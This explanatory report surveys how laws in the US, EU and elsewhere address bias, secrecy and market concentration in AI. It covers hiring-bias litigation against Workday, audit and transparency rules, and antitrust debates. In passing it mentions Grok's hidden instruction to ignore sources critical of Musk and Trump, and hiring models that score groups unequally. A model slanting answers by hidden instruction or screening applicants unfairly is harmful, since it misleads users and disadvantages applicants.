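Researchers can't count on other companies to share records as pymetrics did. A law can make companies correct a biased product, or give other people the information and legal standing to challenge it. Lawmakers writing rules for AI have relied heavily on disclosure, while older discrimination law can force a company to change its product. None of these rules deals directly with concentrated power, which is mainly a matter for competition law and public investment.

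| Rule | Claim it answers | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US disparate-impact law | Bias | Employers must justify practices that disadvantage a group | In force, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Bias and secrecy | Employers publish a bias audit and notify applicants | In force, with little enforcement |
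| Colorado's AI law | Bias and secrecy | Companies notify people and explain adverse decisions | Rewritten in 2026, due to start in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, hiring systems | Bias | Developers test and document systems before sale | Postponed to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Secrecy | Developers summarise training data publicly and give regulators more | In force |
| California's two transparency laws | Secrecy | Developers publish data summaries and safety plans | In force |
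| US order on ideological neutrality | Bias, understood as political slant | Federal suppliers accept neutrality terms | In force |

### Discrimination without intent

American employment law forbids employers to treat people worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, employers can also be liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it.

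In a disparate-impact case, the applicants must first show that a particular practice causes a gap between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicants can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have worked as well and produced a smaller gap.

The usual warning sign for the first step is a ratio of selection rates below 0.8, a threshold from federal guidelines issued in 1978. The CV-screening model that recommended 20% of group A and 12% of group B has a ratio of 12/20, or 0.6.

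This law covers discrimination that a paired test can't detect. A rule against applicants who had taken years off to raise children would probably exclude more women than men, so the employer would have to show that the rule was necessary. The law also suits software, because nobody has to prove that a model or its developer intended to discriminate.

The federal government is now trying to abandon the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates job discrimination, then told its staff to close all pending complaints based only on disparate impact by 30 September. According to Franczek P.C.'s *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025),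 the people who had complained would get letters giving them 90 days to sue. The EEOC's guidance on AI hiring tools is no longer on its website, but the National Law Review notes that Title VII still applies to those tools.

The retreat went further in June 2026, when the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that favours cases of intentional discrimination and targets corporate diversity programmes, according to Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*. The Justice Department then declared the agency's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional, based on the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). That opinion would require evidence of an equally effective alternative practice with less disparate impact. The opinion binds the EEOC but not the courts.

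The EEOC also plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to Ogletree Deakins, the official timetable calls for the withdrawal to take effect in January 2027.

The Justice Department argues that employers who fear liability for any imbalance will hire by race to avoid it. That could happen with software, since a vendor can adjust scores by race to make the groups' selection rates match. But an employer with a job-related reason for a gap already has a defence, and without disparate-impact law an applicant would have to prove intent, which a program does not have. Critics cited by Carrier Management (2025) say that the government is giving up an effective tool just as employers rely more on AI.

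### The Workday case

The EEOC is withdrawing, so applicants have to enforce the law themselves. *Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of whether they can. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening tools and was rejected for all of them. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) describes an application he submitted at 12:55 a.m. that was rejected less than an hour later.

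The speed suggests that software made the decision, but it is little evidence of whether the software discriminated. The number of rejections is also weaker evidence than it seems. Employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to testimony cited in Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers, and with so many applicants there would be many such people. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence about outcomes for groups of applicants.

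Workday argued that it only sells software and that anti-discrimination law covers employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates the job of rejecting applicants to the vendor's software. At the hearing she asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to reject every graduate of historically Black colleges. The employers using it wouldn't know, so they would have no discriminatory intent. If the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

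The ruling closes part of the gap in responsibility that structural critics describe. The judge rejected the claim that Workday itself meant to discriminate, so the case depends on disparate impact. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of everyone who chose to join, reasoning that the applicants all allegedly had "to compete on unequal footing" (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2026).

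On 22 June 2026 the judge mostly refused to dismiss the newer claims against Workday. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California's anti-discrimination law can cover applicants in other states and countries, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Many AI companies are also based there, so the ruling could matter well beyond this case. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were.

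The judge also let one plaintiff pursue a claim that the software uses medical leave and patterns of treatment as signs of ill health. HR Dive reports that this plaintiff has asthma and has survived cancer. The judge dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it, without deciding whether the discrimination occurred.

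In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those people. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features, customers decide whether to switch them on, and recruiters make the decisions. A hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027.

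Workday's filings also show how missing data can weaken a bias claim. According to Workday, the records it handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday adds that applicants who joined the lawsuit reported the same results from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. If that is right, it is a serious problem for the plaintiffs. However, people who join a lawsuit are a poor sample of applicants, and the court has yet to rule on any of this.

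The disputed features either score how well an application fits a job or find past applicants. They are closer to the text-matching systems Wilson and Caliskan tested than to the chatbots in most audits, so the general finding that recent chatbots slightly favour women and Black applicants doesn't resolve the case. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, nobody has established whether the software discriminates. Few applicants have brought such cases, and experts cited by Claims Journal think one reason is that many never learn software screened them.

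States are trying to make such cases easier to bring. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep records from automated hiring systems for four years. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### New York City's audit law

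Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, was meant to inform applicants before they have to sue. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit reports each group's

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group.

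Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.6 would comply. An employer that published nothing would break the law even if its tool treated everyone equally. The law therefore changes who can scrutinise a tool, but any correction depends on the employer's own choice, embarrassing publicity or a lawsuit under other laws. The audits also have to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not have shown how a tool treated older or disabled applicants like those in the Workday case.

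In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audits from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. Some of the employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, so these figures aren't compliance rates. The city's rules apply mainly when a tool's score is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a person. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score less weight, and outsiders can't check.

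Publishing a bad ratio could also give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit, so employers with the worst results have the most reason to publish nothing. Published audits therefore probably overrepresent good results. Some employers can rely on an audit that pools data from several of a vendor's customers, which can hide disparities in individual jobs, as pooling did at pymetrics.

Mills gives a maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day, which would come to about $550,000 over a year. But the city waits mainly for complaints, and an applicant who never got a notice may not know there is a reason to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had received only two complaints in about two years. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same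 companies. The auditors also found that the city's helpline misdirected 75% of their test calls about the law. The city has barely made employers publish their audits, so the evidence so far doesn't rule out that publishing them could reduce bias.

### Colorado and Europe

Colorado went further in 2024 with a law requiring developers and users of AI in important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies would have had to assess the risks and review their systems every year. The technology industry called this costly and vague, and the state first postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In a December 2025 order, the president singled out the law and warned that it might force models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups.

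In May 2026 Colorado replaced the law before it had taken effect. From January 2027, companies will have to tell people when automated technology plays a material part in a decision, explain an adverse result, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review. The new law drops most of the duty to prevent bias in advance. Its remedies would help an applicant rejected because of an incorrect employment date, but someone rejected because of a general bias would have to detect the pattern from a single explanation.

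Human review may also help less than it seems. In the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people followed moderately biased advice almost exactly. A reviewer who knows that an applicant has objected may be more careful, but the experiment didn't test that.

The European Union's AI Act aims to correct hiring systems before anyone uses them. It classes most software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their data for bias, test for accuracy, keep logs and technical documents, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Employers who use such a system will have to tell candidates, and rejected candidates will be able to ask for an explanation of its role. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of whether they work.

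The Act deals with two problems that American law leaves open. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a hiring tool can take on the developer's duties, so neither company can simply blame the other. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. That could prevent gaps like the one Workday describes in its records, where nobody can measure an effect on older applicants because their ages weren't recorded.

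But most developers of hiring software will assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. Private employers generally don't have to assess the effect on people's rights, a duty that falls mainly on public bodies and on companies such as lenders. The Act also doesn't set a maximum gap in outcomes between groups. Regulators will have to decide what counts as adequate testing, and a developer could produce extensive documentation for a system that still makes unfair choices.

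### When the government means political slant

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that uses the word bias very differently. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, meaning developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

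The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts AI. It cites a Google image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders. The order addresses bias that developers add, sometimes while trying to remove bias that a model learned from an unequal society. Researchers like Bender mostly look for learned bias that developers have failed to remove.

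Suppose a model gives Black men lower scores than equally qualified White men because of patterns in its training text. Most bias researchers would call this discrimination even if nobody intended it. It wouldn't violate the neutrality principle, because no developer deliberately encoded it. If the developer then trained the model to raise those scores, researchers would ask whether the new scores were fairer, while an agency might ask whether the developer had added an ideological judgment.

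Supporters of the order can point to real evidence. Post-training made OLMo 3 overrepresent women in most of the jobs tested, and several recent models slightly favour Black applicants. Grok's hidden instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump is a clear case of what the neutrality principle forbids, even though it leaned the other way politically. A government has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a supplier has biased a tool its officials use.

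Critics object that the order isn't neutral, because it treats ideas such as systemic racism as ideology and names no comparable idea from the right. A developer might stop correcting a stereotype for fear of losing federal customers, but leaving it in place is also a choice. Some of those customers spend enough to influence the version sold to everyone else. There is also no agreed test of neutrality. Models' answers to political quizzes change with small differences in wording, so an official could find evidence for or against almost any model.

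In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into contracts. Suppliers must provide documents such as a summary of the model and its rules for acceptable use, and a way to report answers that break the principles, but they can keep the model's weights secret. If a supplier breaks the terms, the agency can charge it the cost of replacing the model. This gives federal buyers, but not the public, some new power to scrutinise developers. To measure the effect on models, researchers would need to compare answers to the same questions before and after the contracts changed, including questions on which the administration would prefer a particular answer.

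### What Europe makes developers publish

The AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to disclose information since August 2025. They must write technical documents for regulators, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence can skip the technical documents, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

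Only the summary of training content has to be public. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text collected. That list could be long and useful. In the reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, a tiny share of websites supplied most of the documents, so the top 10% would cover most of a similar collection. For licensed data, though, a developer need say little more than that it has some.

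A researcher could use such a list to see whether a model learned mostly from American news sites. But they couldn't use it to examine the pages the developer filtered out, which Dodge and colleagues were able to do for C4. Filters can remove a dialect or a community from a website that still appears on the list. The summary is therefore more useful to publishers checking whether a developer used their sites than to people tracing the cause of a bias.

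A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, IBM and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The transparency chapter includes a detailed form covering topics such as computing power and energy. Signatories give the form to regulators on request, but need only consider making it public.

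Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code tended to score slightly higher in the 2025 Transparency Index than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. IBM and Writer account for much of the difference. The other five signatories averaged about 36 points, compared with about 31 for the six companies that hadn't fully signed. IBM was already unusually open before the Code existed, so even the remaining difference may reflect which companies chose to sign rather than any effect of signing.

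This is weak evidence either that the Code increased openness or that the Act has failed. The researchers scored companies soon after the duties began, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers only in August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A later edition of the Index would be better evidence, particularly if it showed that companies had started to disclose what is in their training data.

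The safety chapter requires the most powerful models to undergo tests for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Signatories should also consider risks to fundamental rights, but they don't all have to assess discrimination. A developer could therefore publish an excellent account of its defences against cyberattacks without telling job applicants anything useful about discrimination.

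### California and Washington

California's training-data law took effect in January 2026 and applies to generative AI released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that gives their sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. The law doesn't define "high-level summary" and sets no penalty of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic posted short statements that describe broad categories of data, such as public web pages and material from contractors, but name few sources. xAI sued, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, but in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues.

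These statements comply with a weak reading of the law and add little to what the companies had already said. No one can use them to check a dataset for missing dialects or measure its gender balance. If the law required more specific information, such as a breakdown by language and the names of the largest sources, researchers would learn more and companies would probably reveal few valuable secrets.

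California's other law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has also applied since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their tests when they release a model, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. An efficient developer could build a very capable model below the computing threshold, and the law's definition of catastrophe doesn't include discrimination.

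Publishing a plan lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI disputed this. Only California's attorney general can take a company to court under this law, so a watchdog can only complain and wait for the attorney general to act.

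The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator for the most advanced models and empower it to block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead used its existing powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy; the reported subjects don't include discrimination. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena can obtain internal records that no company would publish voluntarily, and those records can show whether public claims about safety were true. But the public may learn little unless the FTC brings a case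 or publishes its findings.

On 4 December 2026, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations over incidents they had disclosed in the summer. An investigation might lead to better safeguards, but it could also discourage other companies from disclosing their failures. Mandatory incident reporting, such as California's, reduces that problem because a company that hides an incident risks an additional penalty.

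## What could reduce concentration, and what has been tried?

Audits and incident reports can make a model safer, but they do not change its maker's position in the market. Suppose every hospital in a country uses one company's model to summarise patient records, and independent testers find it accurate for all groups of patients. The company could still double its price or stop serving the hospitals. Critics who see the harm as structural therefore want to change who controls the inputs needed to build models, how easily customers can leave and who has bargaining power.

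*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who argue that market power in AI does "a double harm" by lowering displaced workers' wages while raising AI prices. Testing a model's answers would not detect either effect. Opponents of intervention fear that antitrust scrutiny would slow innovation and adoption. Some safety researchers also worry that wider access would give more people dangerous capabilities. This is a serious objection to releasing a powerful model's weights, but it hardly applies to making it cheaper to move files between clouds.

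### Competition enforcement

A competition authority can block a merger or order a dominant company to stop excluding its rivals. These powers mainly apply to chips, cloud computing and the channels through which models reach customers. So far, authorities have mostly studied the AI industry rather than changed it.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published its first review of foundation models in September 2023. In an April 2024 update, it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It then examined several of these links under merger law. Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic didn't qualify for a full investigation. Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, but the authority cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. In March 2025 the authority closed its inquiry into Microsoft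 and OpenAI after concluding that Microsoft influenced OpenAI but didn't control it. Merger law applies to one deal at a time, so it was poorly suited to the network of links the authority had described.

The FTC examined three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, its staff found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and gets $3 billion back as payment for computing, rival clouds lose the chance to compete for that business. The staff warned that such terms could make switching cloud providers expensive and give investors sensitive information, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Later that year, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts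 in a deal the two companies negotiated themselves. Commercial pressure can therefore loosen these ties, although regulators' attention may have helped.

Authorities are now looking at AI agents. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, by France's Autorité de la concurrence, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the world market for agents. Even if the three had equal shares, the HHI would be above 2,350, well over the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The authority observes that some agents are becoming platforms, where people use other companies' services without leaving the agent. Agents that automate shopping weren't yet available in France, so the authority tested how two existing agents recommended products and cited their sources. The opinion doesn't find that anyone broke the law, but it comes much earlier in the market's development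 than most investigations of search engines and app stores did.

On 4 December the same authority co-hosted a meeting of G7 competition authorities in Paris, which it announced in *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a summit can help authorities compare evidence, but each must still bring cases under its own laws.

Nvidia has a $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. Bologa reports that the US Justice Department is inquiring into the deal and that European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep the site open to every make of chip. Ten civil society organisations have warned that Europe could come to depend on Nvidia's chips instead of other companies' models.

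Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million. EU review is normally automatic only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of revenue in the EU. A test based on revenue misses small companies in important positions. In 2024 the European Commission still reviewed Nvidia's purchase of the start-up Run:ai, at Italy's request. The Commission approved the purchase, but Nvidia challenged its power to review the deal, and an EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

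The FTC is also reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to much of the industry and also competes in data-centre chips. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* describes a loss of experienced staff at the FTC and DOJ, which may leave them less able to pursue such cases.

An older antitrust case has produced one of the few binding orders that affect language models. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised search, barred it from making exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search. The order came almost five years after the government sued in October 2020, about two years before ChatGPT was released.

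Defenders of large companies argue that heavy enforcement discourages investment. Justice Antonin Scalia made that argument in the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*, which concerned a telephone company's duty to share its network. The argument is strongest when an authority forces a company to share something it built, and much weaker when an authority blocks a merger. Blocking the Hugging Face deal, for example, would leave Nvidia with everything it has now.

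### Switching and interoperability

Some governments also set rules in advance, so that customers don't have to wait years for a court ruling. Switching rules make it cheaper to leave a supplier, and interoperability rules require different companies' products to work together. Both kinds of rules apply to cloud computing and to products built on models.

Cloud companies have often charged customers to take their data elsewhere. At five cents a gigabyte, for example, moving a million gigabytes would cost $50,000. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. But a customer may also have to rewrite its software and retrain its staff, which can cost far more than the charge. Britain's competition authority found in its 2025 cloud inquiry that fewer than 1% of customers switched each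 year.

Interoperability rules matter most to makers of independent AI agents, who need access to their competitors' products. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into a Meta policy that barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp but let Meta's own assistant stay. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must let competing AI services use the Android features that Gemini uses.

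Letting outside agents read a phone's messages creates new ways to steal those messages. The phone's maker could certify trustworthy agents and ask users for permission, but it may also sell a competing agent, so an independent body would have to review its refusals to certify others.

Gahntz recommends interoperability and lower cloud switching costs because they would help whether or not models become interchangeable or cheap to build. These measures would make it easier for customers to switch suppliers, but they can't increase the number of suppliers.

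### Inputs that antitrust can't reach

The most concentrated layers of the supply chain are the hardest for antitrust to change. Having a monopoly is legal in the United States and the EU, so ASML would have to abuse its position before an authority could act. Even then, a court could fine ASML or order it to sell on fair terms, but it couldn't create a second company able to make extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

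A foreign government can shield a supplier from another country's antitrust law. In 2021 an American appeals court threw out a $147 million judgment against Chinese vitamin C producers because Chinese law had required them to coordinate their prices. The Chinese state decides whether to ban gallium exports, so an antitrust case against such a ban would be even less likely to succeed.

The US government can also cut off access to American models. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security. Anthropic complied by suspending both models for every customer, as Chan (2026) reports in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. More competition between American developers wouldn't have protected European customers, because the government could have given all of those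 developers the same order. The European Commission had announced a package that month to support European technology, and Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries build an alternative to the largest AI companies.

### Public computing and public models

A government can buy computing power for universities and start-ups, or pay to develop a model. Switzerland has done both, funding a public supercomputer and the open model Apertus, which developers trained on it. Public investment reaches the computing and model layers directly, but governments have far less to spend than the companies they hope to challenge.

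| Plan | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Proposal by a US government task force for a national AI research resource (2023) | $2.6 billion over six years |
| EU fund for very large AI computing centres (2025) | €20 billion |
| Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face (2026) | $12.93 billion |
| SoftBank's data-centre plan in France (2026) | up to €75 billion |

The SoftBank figure comes from *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026). SoftBank's plan for one country is nearly four times the size of the EU fund, which also depends partly on private money. Nvidia's price for a single website is about five times what the American task force wanted for six years of public computing. France is now trying to combine public and private funding. The Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026) appeared on 2 December alongside the launch of EFAI, a public-private initiative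 for research on "sovereign" European AI.

These budgets look more adequate if the goal is research. IBM spent about $10 million in total on Granite 3 8B, so $2.6 billion could pay for 260 projects of that size. Even if public models didn't match the best commercial ones, they could give researchers the training data and intermediate versions they need to trace a bias. OLMo already does this.

But much of the money would go to companies that already dominate the supply chain. The American research resource began as a pilot in 2024, partly with computing donated by companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. Gahntz wants governments to attach structural conditions to their AI spending and to use public procurement strategically. For example, governments might require publicly funded software to run on several makes of chip. That would cost more at first, but later buyers could choose a cheaper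 chip without rewriting the software.

### Open weights as policy

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can compete to run it, and customers can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. Governments can encourage developers to do this by funding open models, buying them or regulating them more lightly. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured open models, and the EU's AI Act exempts some of them from some documentation requirements.

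The main objection to publishing models is that anyone can then remove their safeguards. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, and suggested alternatives such as giving vetted researchers access. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that the risk should be judged by how much more harm people could do with an open model than with the tools they already have. They found too little research to assess this for most kinds of misuse. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks.

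Those conclusions are about much weaker models. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from restrictions on open ones. But even a much smaller capability for sabotage would be a good reason to test a model before publishing its weights.

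A developer could also delay publishing weights until defenders have prepared for what the model can do. Competitors would then get only an older model, which would do little to challenge the leaders.

### Bargaining over data

Vincent, Prewitt and Li doubt that openness spreads power very far (*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, 2025). They start with an old problem in economics, which is that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. As AI makes public information easier for everyone to analyse, they argue, the advantage goes to whoever has the money to act on it. For example, a published chemistry result may help a student write an essay, but a company with laboratories can turn it into a product.

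One proposal is a middle course between keeping information secret and giving it away. A guild or trust would hold the work or data of many writers, scientists or patients and negotiate with AI companies on their behalf. It could demand payment, forbid some uses and require developers to report how they used the material. This remedy applies to training data, and it could reduce secrecy as well as concentration.

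Competition law is an obstacle to joint bargaining, because independent writers who agree on a price may look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create a safe harbour, a rule stating which kinds of joint bargaining are legal. They acknowledge that a group of workers could also gain too much power. A safe harbour could limit that risk by leaving members free to make their own deals.

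News publishers have tried something similar. A 2021 Australian law let them bargain collectively with Google and Facebook, and both companies soon signed deals. But Meta announced in 2024 that it wouldn't renew its deals, and in Canada it had blocked news on its platforms instead of paying. AI developers could also refuse to bargain if they already have enough old text or can replace it with synthetic data. Vincent and colleagues argue that models would get worse if people stopped producing new information. A guild would therefore probably have the most leverage over material that developers don't yet have, such as detailed health records.

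To keep licence fees from shutting out newcomers, the proposal suggests a free licence for everyone except market leaders.

### Public ownership stakes

Governments could also take shares in AI companies, as the United States did in August 2025 when it acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel. The public would receive part of the profits. This could lessen a danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which wages shrink and most income goes to the owners of AI.

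Owning a stake in an AI company can give a government a reason to protect it. Suppose a government owns 10% of a developer that raises its prices and earns an extra $10 billion. The government gains $1 billion, while customers pay the whole $10 billion. Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable". An independent fund could hold the shares to reduce the conflict of interest, but this wouldn't give customers another supplier. Ordinary taxes could raise the money without making the government a part-owner of a company it regulates.

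### Safety agreements between competitors

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea the same day, though OpenAI's Sam Altman didn't think companies needed to wait for an exemption. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

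The subscribers' objection is understandable. Suppose two developers each plan to release a better model in January but agree to wait until July. Both get six more months for testing, but their customers pay the same price for an older product, and neither developer risks losing them to the other. A developer that waited alone would take that risk. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies had described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down unilaterally.

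American law makes it hard to excuse such an agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 a professional society that had stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. But the subscribers suing the AI companies must still prove there was an agreement, and public statements of support for an essay are fairly weak evidence of one.

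Enforcers reacted within days. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, Godoy reported. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more welcoming, saying the next day that she would invite the leading developers to discuss how to support their efforts to "pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

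Her own competition chief took a different view, saying on 17 September that competition reduces the risks of AI. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* also reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' exemption request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

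Competition is much better at preventing AI agents from harming a developer's customers than at preventing customers from using agents to harm others. A business that loses files because of an agent's mistake can switch to a safer agent, so the developer has a reason to prevent such mistakes. If a criminal uses an agent to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have been the developer's customer and so may have no business to take elsewhere, while the criminal would prefer a product with fewer safeguards.

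Many antitrust specialists want advice from the agencies instead of an exemption. That was the most common answer when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over an exemption suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they too propose a way to organise safety talks.

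Such advice could distinguish between kinds of cooperation. Two developers that share a test for dangerous hacking skills can still compete on price and choose when to release their models. A shared minimum safety standard restricts them more, and could shut out a newcomer if meeting it is expensive. A joint release date or a cap on capabilities removes part of the competition between them, so it needs the strongest justification and the closest outside supervision.

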